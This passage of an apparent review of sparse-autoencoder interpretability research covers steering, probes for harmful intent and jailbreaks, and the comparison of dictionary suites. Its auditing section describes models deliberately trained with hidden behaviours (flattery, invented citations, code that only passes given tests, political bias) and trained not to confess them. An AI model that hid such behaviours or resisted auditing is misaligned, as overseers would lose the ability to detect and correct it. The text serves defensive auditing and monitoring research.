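| SAE, feature chosen by examples | Uses the feature with the highest AUC on labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Learns a direction that separates labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest overall score above zero is 1, when all three ratings are 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least five out of six SAE-steered replies scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. The ratings don't cover factual accuracy, so a reply like Goodfire's at strength 1.4 could do well on this benchmark.

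A direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily make the model express it. Between the two SAE rows, choosing the feature with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, closing most of the gap to the best methods, but did not improve steering. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection but worse at steering than either SAE method.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains part of the SAEs' poor performance. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested how much steering could improve with better labels. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, got that label. They then removed features that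 seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best remaining matches for each site. On several sites the steering scores came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but stayed below the scores for prompting.

This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA favours SAEs. The new test covers the features that best match some tag, while *AxBench* starts from a sample of concepts and tests how well each method produces them. The new labels were also simpler, and prompting scored higher with them too. LoRA might also have scored higher with them, but its score comes from the original concepts. The result shows that some carefully picked features steer well, but not that a dictionary will have a good steering feature for a concept chosen in advance.

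Jørgensen and Hansen also found little difference in steering between very sparse dictionaries, with about 10 active features per token, and denser ones. This counts against Goodfire's preference for sparse dictionaries, at least on Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in products, because a successful intervention confirms that a feature's label is right.

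Goodfire proposed product uses, including Auto Steer, a tool that chose features and steering strengths from a short prompt. It also describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests. When a detector found a jailbreak pattern, the system strengthened Llama's refusal feature. Goodfire reports that this made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks with no loss of performance. Because the system steers only when the detector is triggered, ordinary replies avoid the damage that constant steering can cause. But the detector has to be reliable, since the model gets no extra protection when a jailbreak is missed, and a false alarm makes it refuse a harmless request.

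### Classification and monitoring

The standard tool for detecting a known concept is a linear probe. Researchers use labelled examples to learn one weight for each number in the activation, and the weighted sum is the score. An SAE probe does the same with the values of selected features. Supporters hoped that a probe built from a few meaningful features would need fewer examples and be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

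Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes, which are classifiers trained on SAE features, improve on conventional classifiers. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma 2 9B, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they trained five conventional kinds of classifier and kept whichever did best on validation examples. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates and compared the two choices on new examples. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the new examples.

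The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, and assigning random answers to up to half of the training examples. SAE probes did not improve average performance under any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test texts, including the French translation, they often did worse than ordinary probes. The team reports replicating its core results on Llama-3.1-8B with the dictionaries of He and colleagues.

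One of their experiments shows how a weak baseline can make SAEs look better. SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the team added a conventional probe that also used the whole text.

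Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used Gemma 2 features to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language. They added up each feature's values over the whole text and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Their classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found) and outperformed probes on the model's activations. But those probes read only the last token, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the SAE and how much from reading the rest of the text.

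Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety monitoring, detecting whether a user of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B wants to do harm. Some harmful requests used a jailbreak, and some harmless ones looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on this test. Probes with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, where the team had expected SAEs to have the advantage.

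The team fine-tuned its dictionaries on conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap. It also trained linear probes on the SAE's output instead of the original activation. Performance on unfamiliar data fell by 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one, while performance on the training data fell by only about 0.001. Some of the information that helps a probe generalise is evidently in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

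Smith and colleagues do not settle on one cause. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not give a good probe that uses few features. The dictionary may also lack the right features, or may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real one. Despite this uncertainty, the team gave SAE research a lower priority, citing its own results and those of Kantamneni and Wu, and recommended linear probes as a way to monitor models with little compute.

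Goodfire reports a financial sentiment classifier built from three features of Llama 3.1 8B: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". It was 75% accurate, and it is easy to interpret because a person can see which of the three features decided each case. Showing that it is also a good classifier would require comparing it with a linear probe trained on the same examples.

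### Discovering what one did not look for

An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without the labels that a probe needs. This is the main argument for SAEs after the negative results. Smith and colleagues give an example from their own project, in which the harmless and harmful prompts came from different datasets. One of the SAE features that best separated the two sets apparently detected question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other differences in format before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the ordinary probe's near-perfect result.

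Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries in two datasets. In one, for telling AI-written text from human text, a single feature had an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In the other, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar often did not match the labels. The team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe.

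The researchers could also reach the same suspicions without an SAE. They trained an ordinary probe on the AI-text task, ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and saw that it responded most to punctuation. The SAE's advantage is partly convenience, because somebody has already trained the dictionary and labelled the features. It can also separate patterns that a single probe would mix. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, two of the researchers call their results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones, though they still think it reasonable to work on better SAEs.

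If discovery is the SAE's strength, a fair test should ask researchers to find something without being told what it is. Auditing does this.

### Auditing a model with a hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter the user or defer to users who are wrong. Others favour Russia's geopolitical interests, invent citations on AI safety, or express scepticism when asked about specific AI regulation.

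The team taught each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it. It then trained the models not to confess when asked, using one of two methods. The first fine-tuned them on conversations without confessions. The second, called KTO, also penalised confessions directly and made the models more resistant to confessing. Across the 14 behaviours, this gave 56 models.

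The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and change the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After 25,000 tokens of investigation it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the behaviour. Each tool had 16 runs on each of the 56 models, for a total of 896.

For the SAE tool, the team ran 50 general prompts through the target model and applied Goodfire's dictionary at layer 50. They collected the 50 most active features at each token and used a language model to discard tokens whose feature labels had no common theme. The auditor read what remained. The dictionary came from the original Llama 3.3, so it was not trained on activations from the altered models, and Goodfire had removed some features before release.

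Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write varied openings of texts, which the target continued without the chat format. Two similar tools, one that had the target write the user's messages and one that forced its replies to begin with chosen words, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three reads the model's activations. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the SAE provided little benefit for any of the four types of model.

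The SAE clearly helped with one model, which had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation. The auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy until the bias became apparent. On the same model, the auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't read activations. The SAE was the weakest of the four tools for which the team reports results on this model.

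One failure helps explain why the SAE gave little benefit overall. When one model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that only passes the given tests. The SAE tool returned a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never tested for this behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, because the agent had the evidence but did not form the right hypothesis from it. A better agent might do more with the same features, so the low benefit reflects the agent as well as the dictionary.

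The training method also affected which tools helped. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five tools that read or change activations averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. With KTO, they averaged about four percentage points below chat alone. No tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then had KTO training. An SAE result from a single hidden behaviour or a single training method is therefore weak evidence about auditing in general.

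### Newer tools for the same task

Natural language autoencoders replace an SAE's list of features with a written explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in May 2026. One part, the activation verbalizer, describes an activation in ordinary language. This description serves as the autoencoder's code, so training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt. An auditor can read the description directly instead of interpreting dozens of labels.

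*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that auditing agents using these autoencoders outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to its training data. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a version for Llama 70B at layer 53, close to Goodfire's layer 50, with demonstrations of deception, planning and changes of persona.

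A natural language autoencoder's written explanations can contain false claims, whereas an SAE only shows that a feature is active, so any mistakes are in the feature's label. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed extensions that reduce the number of false claims and combine activations from several layers and tokens. They also found that performance on all their tests improved early in training, but longer training could make some auditing results worse. Researchers who use a published natural language autoencoder should therefore test its explanations by other means, as they would a feature label.

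Hidden behaviours can also be tested for without reading activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour and counting the steps the model takes to learn it. Models that already have the behaviour in hidden form learn it in fewer steps. The method needs a suspected behaviour to start from, so it could be used to test hypotheses from an SAE or a natural language autoencoder.

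### What a 70B chat model adds

Most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* make sense only in a chat model, because they require a user and a stable assistant role. Examples are deferring to a mistaken user, growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, building an emotional bond, and denying a habit when asked. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B can continue a transcript in which an assistant flatters someone, but it would continue one with a rude assistant just as readily. It has no usual way of treating users that an auditor could call flattering or deceptive, and no trained habit of refusal to strengthen or weaken.

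This difference is due more to chat training than to size. Sheshadri and colleagues also made versions of their models from Qwen 3 14B, which is a fifth the size of the Llama model. Size may matter more for what a steered or audited model knows and how well it follows instructions. In *AxBench*, the average steering score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the score for SAEs stayed at about 0.16. If that trend continues, the gap would be wider in a 70B model, but Wu and colleagues did not test models that large.

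Goodfire found features in the 70B model for fine distinctions between types of behaviour, but had not verified that they have different effects. If a dictionary of the 8B base model lacked such features, the cause could be the model's smaller size or its lack of chat training. Comparing the 70B model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would test the effect of size while keeping chat training roughly constant, and comparing the base and chat versions of the 8B model would test the effect of chat training. In either comparison, a feature missing from a dictionary may still be present in the model.

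## How suites from different laboratories differ

The features a researcher finds also depend on who trained the dictionary. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024, two months before Llama Scope. Gemma Scope's main release has more than 400 dictionaries, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues published each at several sparsity levels, for a total of more than 2,000.

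DeepMind followed in December 2025 with *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) in May 2026. The paper lists 14 groups of dictionaries for seven models. Each group has one dictionary for every layer of a model, all with the same width and k, which makes 544 dictionaries in total.

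### Training text and chat models

All these laboratories except Goodfire trained their autoencoders mainly on ordinary pretraining text. Llama Scope's training text is public, so anyone can check how often a topic occurs in it. Google and Alibaba used their own text, which outsiders can't search.

The choice of training text affects what a dictionary handles well. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different parts of the Pile. Its reconstructions damaged next-token prediction least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. The team suspects Europarl fared worst because Gemma Scope's training text was mostly English.

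Qwen-Scope has features for Chinese and for classical Chinese. In one example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked the features by how strongly they responded, found one for Chinese, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. In another, raising the classical Chinese feature shifted a modern story into a classical style. These are single cases, so they don't show how reliably such features steer the model's output.

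The suites differ more in how they treat chat models. Gemma Scope has chat dictionaries for only three layers of the 9B model. Lieberum and colleagues trained these on the same pretraining documents, wrapped in Gemma's chat markers, so the dictionaries learned from the chat format but not from conversations. Training also excluded the tokens that open the user's turn, whose activations are much larger than the rest. A researcher looking for features on those tokens should expect poor results.

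Every base-model dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 has a counterpart for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues made each chat dictionary by training the base one further on conversations, with user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another public collection and replies written by Gemma. Because the chat dictionary starts from the base one, researchers can compare the two feature by feature. Qwen-Scope has no such pairs, because its only chat dictionaries are for Qwen3.5-27B and it has none for the base version of that model.

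### Sites and layers

Llama Scope and the Gemma suites cover the attention and MLP blocks as well as the residual stream. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, so its features reflect the combined output of the layers up to that point but don't show which block produced it.

Sites with the same name can also differ. Llama Scope's attention dictionaries read the output of the whole attention block, while Gemma's read the outputs of the separate attention heads, before the block's last matrix combines them. A direction from one of these Gemma dictionaries is therefore not in the residual stream, so a researcher can't compare it directly with a residual-stream feature.

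The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope teams disagree about which site is hardest to reconstruct without harming the model. Gemma Scope reports that delta loss was consistently highest at the residual stream. It suggests that a small error there affects everything that follows, while a single block contributes only a small part of the stream. Llama Scope reports that its residual-stream dictionaries generally did best, including on delta loss. It suggests that a single block's output may contain only fragments of some features, which would add noise. Both papers define delta loss the same way, so the formula can't explain the disagreement.

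Gemma Scope 2 adds skip-transcoders, which are transcoders with an extra matrix W applied to the MLP's input x:

predicted output = D f + c + W x

In a skip-transcoder, the linear skip connection W handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features only have to cover the rest. This improves reconstruction at a given L0. However, a concept the MLP passes on linearly may have no feature in a skip-transcoder, even if an ordinary transcoder like Llama Scope's would have one.

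The suite's crosscoders span four layers of one model rather than two models. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and later ones, so a concept that persists through the model may need only one feature, whereas Llama Scope needs one for each layer.

Two of the Qwen models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs and sends a token through only a few of them. The MLP outputs still go into a single residual stream, so an ordinary SAE can be used on it. For every layer of these models, the Qwen team trained a narrow dictionary with k = 50 and a wide one with k = 100. If a feature appears only in the wide dictionary, the cause could be the greater width or the larger k. For its other models, the team kept the width fixed and changed only k.

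### Width and feature splitting

Llama Scope has a feature for Brexit in its wide dictionary at layer 15, but not in its narrow one, which reads the same activations. The closest feature in the narrow dictionary is a general one for historical movements.

He and colleagues found the Brexit feature by starting from a feature for events that harm humanity and collecting its nearest neighbours in the wide dictionary. They conclude from this comparison that splitting also leads to new features, but the comparison doesn't establish that. A Brexit direction could be a sum of the narrower dictionary's features for Britain, referendums and the European Union without being very close to any of them. If those three directions were perpendicular and contributed equally, its cosine similarity with each would be only 0.58.

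Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that a dictionary learns single features for combinations of features that often occur together, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. A single feature for a combination of three, for example, reduces the number of active features from three to one. Gemma Scope includes dictionaries of six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288 features, at one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so that researchers can study the extra features in the wider dictionaries. It is still unclear whether learning combinations makes a dictionary more or less useful.

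### Absorption and Matryoshka training

Sparsity can also stop a general feature from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) calls this "feature absorption" and gives the example of pigs and mammals. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by having one feature for pigs and another for "mammals except pigs".

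Suppose the model represents "mammal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the mammal is a pig, so a pig's activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs both features to describe a pig. A second dictionary replaces the pig direction with (0.71, 0.71), which points halfway between the two. It can describe a pig with that feature alone, at a value of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation, but the second has a lower L0.

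The mammal feature in the second dictionary is active on dogs, cats and horses, so its label will probably be "mammals", but anyone who uses it to detect mammals will miss pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same problem with a feature for words starting with S, which might be active on 95% of such words and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, counteracts this. The loss includes the reconstruction error of the whole dictionary and also the errors when only the first m features are available, for several values of m:

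loss = sum over m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the usual sparsity term is added to the loss. Suppose the mammal feature is among the first m and the pig feature isn't. On a pig, the first dictionary reconstructs (1, 0) from the first m features, with an error of 1. The second has none of those features active and reconstructs (0, 0), with an error of 2. The additional loss is therefore lower for the dictionary in which the mammal feature is active on pigs. It doesn't favour either dictionary if both features are among the first m or if neither is.

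Google used a version of the Matryoshka loss for Gemma Scope 2, partly to reduce absorption. The loss also roughly orders features by how often they are active. McDougall and colleagues found that low-numbered features are active much more often than high-numbered ones. They list as an open problem whether Matryoshka training also resolves feature splitting.

### L0 and sparsity method

The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have a target L0 of about 10 or 100 at every layer, and 10, 50 or 150 at four selected layers. Google's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most people who study or steer behaviour use the 262,144-feature residual-stream dictionaries with an L0 of 30 to 60, which exist only at those four layers.

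Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often makes features easier to interpret, while a higher one improves reconstruction and reduces absorption. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and both Goodfire dictionaries fall within that range. McDougall and colleagues saw little effect of L0 on interpretability on Gemma 3 1B.

The method that enforces sparsity seems to matter less for readability. Human raters found little difference between JumpReLU, TopK and gated features from Gemma 2 9B, and GPT-4o rated Llama Scope's TopK features about the same as ReLU ones. But the method does affect how researchers can check a dictionary's fit. With Llama Scope or Gemma Scope, an unusual L0 can be a sign that the dictionary fits new activations badly. Qwen-Scope uses strict TopK, which fixes L0, so researchers can't use this check on its dictionaries.

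The suites also differ in how they handle very common features. Gemma Scope has a cluster of features that are active on a large share of tokens. The Gemma Scope 2 team penalised such features and eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. He et al. aimed only to keep those below 2% of the dictionary. At an L0 of 50, the narrow dictionary always meets this target, because at most 500 of its features, or 1.5%, can be active that often.

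### First tokens, scale and labels

The first token of a text often has an extremely large activation, which can dominate the reconstruction error. Llama Scope and the Gemma suites exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text from training. The Qwen team instead removed activations with extremely large norms, which were most common at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Researchers should exclude the same activations before interpreting a suite's features, because its dictionaries were not trained to reconstruct them.

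Gemma's dictionaries take raw activations as input, and so do Llama Scope's after conversion. Their feature values therefore follow the scale of each layer's activations, so a value of 20 may be high at one layer and ordinary at another.

Each suite's labels come from a different procedure. GPT-4o described and graded a sample of Llama Scope's features using the texts that activate them most strongly. For a sample of Gemma 2 9B features, Lieberum and colleagues report human ratings and a test of how well a language model could predict a feature's values from its description. McDougall and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and then pick out, from a mixed list, the texts that activate it. This last test can catch labels that are too broad, which grading only the strongest examples would miss. If a search for "refusal" finds a feature in one suite and none in another, the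 labelling may be the reason.

### Why the headline scores do not compare

Llama Scope's explained variance leaves out the usual step, which both Gemma papers include, of subtracting the average activation. To see how far apart the two formulas can be, let E be the average squared error, V the average squared distance from the mean activation, and M the squared length of that mean:

usual explained variance = 1 − E / V

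Llama Scope's explained variance = 1 − E / (V + M)

The second line assumes that the averages are taken before dividing, whereas Llama Scope gives its formula for a single activation. If M is three times V, a dictionary with a usual explained variance of 80% scores 95% by Llama Scope's formula. The gap depends on M, which varies by layer and model, so no fixed correction exists.

Including the first token can also inflate the explained variance. Suppose 99 activations each have a squared length of 100 and a squared error of 20. The explained variance, calculated without subtracting the mean, is 80%. Adding a first-token activation with a squared length of 100,000 and a squared error of 100 raises it to 98%, although the dictionary reconstructs the other 99 no better than before.

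Goodfire doesn't report explained variance, and the Qwen team's account of its training includes neither explained variance nor delta loss. When two suites both report delta loss, the figures come from different models and texts, and Gemma Scope's results on the Pile show how much the text alone can affect the result. A fair comparison requires running both dictionaries on the same activations, so both must belong to the same layer of the same model.

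### What SAEBench can settle

SAEBench compares SAEs trained with different methods. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They also evaluated Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They did not test the Llama suites, Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope, so the results can show which training methods work well on Gemma 2 but can't be used to rank those suites.

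At the usual L0 values, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, despite slightly worse reconstruction. The measures included absorption and RAVEL, which tests whether changing an SAE's features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. Absorption worsened in wider dictionaries for every method, but only slightly for Matryoshka.

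Two of the five measures have since turned out to be unreliable. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender, and tests whether deleting a few gender features corrects it. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features for one profession and tests whether only the classifier for that profession gets worse. Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, audited both measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

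Chanin built artificial activations from known features so he could tell how good each SAE was. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When he deleted 500 features on Gemma 2 2B, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. He recommends against using either metric.

He also ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary. In SAEBench's original test of single features as classifiers, two dictionaries must differ by at least 0.035 in accuracy for one run of each to separate them. A newer version, based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, lowers that threshold to 0.004. Even so, most measures couldn't reliably separate SAEs that differed in a single training setting.

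The main evidence for Matryoshka training is therefore its results on absorption, which Chanin didn't audit, and on RAVEL, whose overall score was stable in his tests. Both results come from Gemma 2 2B. They make it likely that Gemma Scope 2 has less absorption than an ordinary suite of the same width and L0, but a direct test would need an ordinary dictionary for the same layer of Gemma 3.

| | Llama Scope | Goodfire | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
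|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B |
| Base or chat | Base | Chat | Base; 9B chat at three layers | Both, in pairs | Base; chat for the 27B only |
| Training text | SlimPajama | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Gemma 1 pretraining text | Gemma 3 pretraining text; conversations for chat | In-house pretraining text |
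| Layers | All | One per model | All for 2B and 9B; three for 27B | All | All |
| Sites | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders for 2B | As Gemma Scope, plus skip-transcoders and crosscoders | Residual stream |
| Width | 32,768 and 131,072 | 65,536 for 70B | 16,384 to about 1 million | 16,384 to about 1 million | 32,768 to 131,072 |
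| L0 | About 50 | 91 and 121 | Several per dictionary | About 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |
| Method | TopK, then a threshold | ReLU with L1 | JumpReLU | JumpReLU with Matryoshka loss | TopK |
| Explained variance | Mean not subtracted | Not reported | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted | Not given with the training details |

Llama Scope suits work that follows features through every layer of a Llama base model, and Goodfire's dictionaries suit work on a single layer of a large chat model. Gemma Scope is the best choice for studying SAEs themselves, because it has a range of widths and others have tested it. Gemma Scope 2 is suited to comparing base and chat models and studying how features interact across layers. Qwen-Scope suits research on Chinese text or mixture-of-experts models.

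## Whether two dictionaries of the same model agree

Two dictionaries of the same model often don't match, so a mismatch between the dictionaries of two models doesn't by itself show that the models differ. SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed, and runs that differ only in their seed learn partly different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a wide dictionary for Llama 3 8B had a counterpart in a second run.

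This limits what a comparison between models can show. Suppose a researcher finds counterparts in another model for 25% of Llama's features. Of those Llama features, 70% would lack counterparts even in a second dictionary of Llama itself, so the choice of model may account for only about five percentage points of the missing 75%.

### Pairing the features

Feature numbers are arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries has to begin with pairing their features. Researchers usually compute the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other. They can then pair each feature with its nearest neighbour, which lets several features share a partner, or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity.

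Suppose one dictionary has features G and H, and the other has R and S. G has a cosine of 0.9 with R and 0.8 with S, while H has 0.85 with R and 0.2 with S. R is the nearest neighbour of both G and H. A one-to-one assignment can pair G with R and H with S, for a total cosine of 1.1, or G with S and H with R, for a total of 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the second assignment because its total is higher, even though G is closer to R than to S.

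Such conflicts are rare in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the algorithm paired the vast majority of features with their nearest neighbours. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

The definition of a match makes more difference. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the detectors and once on the directions. They count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the directions, which is less strict. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the strict count, a looser count and the average similarity. The average alone doesn't show how many features match. An average of 0.8 could mean that every feature has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner, so all of them match,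 or that three quarters have a cosine of 1 and the rest have 0.2, so a quarter have no counterpart.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.14. But a shared offset can raise the chance level. Activations in the residual stream are not centred on zero, so vectors close to the average activation point in roughly the same direction. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered activations from Pythia-160M. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, and it fell to almost zero when they subtracted the mean activation. Dictionaries with directions near the mean will therefore seem to agree more than they do unless researchers subtract the mean first.

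### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. One group of features had close counterparts in the other run, while a second group was matched mostly with unrelated features. By the strict matching rule, the runs shared 42% of their features.

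The Llama 3 8B dictionaries had 131,072 features and also covered an MLP. The two runs shared 30% of their features, or about 39,000, which leaves about 92,000 without a counterpart.

The share of features unique to one dictionary falls only slowly as more dictionaries are trained. Paulo and Belrose trained nine for the Pythia layer and measured the share of features in each that had no counterpart in any of the others. This share was 58% with two dictionaries and about 35% with nine. The best-fitting curve levels off above zero, which suggests that each dictionary would have some unique features however many others they trained.

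Many of these unmatched features have a clear meaning. The team tested each feature's automatic label on 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't, so guessing would score 0.5. Features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. For example, one run's feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.87. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and activated on short groups of characters inside words.

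A researcher who had only the second dictionary might have concluded that Pythia doesn't represent such citations separately. This is another reason to distrust claims that a model doesn't represent something, and unlike Goodfire's removal of features, it applies to every dictionary.

### What makes runs agree more

In Paulo and Belrose's tests, agreement between dictionaries fell as they got wider or had more active features per token, and rose with longer training. It was lowest at the early layers and the last layer. ReLU and gated dictionaries with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK dictionaries, even at similar sparsity.

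The advantage of L1 fits earlier work. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 Small learned similar features from different seeds. Dictionaries trained to preserve the model's output, without having to reconstruct the activation, differed a lot between seeds. They were similar again when training also required the activations in later layers to stay close to their original values. Evidently, many different sets of features can preserve the model's output.

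Gerasimov and colleagues compared more methods on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in each dictionary. Stable features in the table reappear in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable ones in at most 5%. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Method | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
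| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The most reproducible method reconstructs activations worst, but methods that reconstruct equally well can differ in reproducibility. JumpReLU with 93 active features and TopK with 80 both reached an explained variance of 90.2%, yet 3.8% of the JumpReLU features were unstable, compared with 11.8% for TopK. As the training text increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable TopK features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

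Llama Scope's wide dictionaries use TopK during training and have as many features as the Llama dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose tested, so a second run might well produce a substantially different dictionary. Goodfire's L1 dictionaries may be more reproducible. Both inferences are rough, because the Llama test covered an MLP of an older model and the table is for GPT-2.

### How often one feature reappears

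With two runs, each feature either has a counterpart or doesn't. A feature that appears in half of all runs will look shared in one comparison and unmatched in the next. To estimate how likely a given feature is to reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries for layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens. They chose one as the reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95:

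reappearance probability = (runs with a direction at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95

A feature with a counterpart in 76 of the 95 runs has a probability of 0.8. In the table, stable features have counterparts in at least 91 runs, and unstable ones in at most four. The average over all features was about 0.75, so two runs typically matched on three quarters of their directions. The 42% for Pythia is lower partly because Paulo and Belrose also required the detectors to match. Their dictionary was twice as wide and was for an MLP instead of the residual stream.

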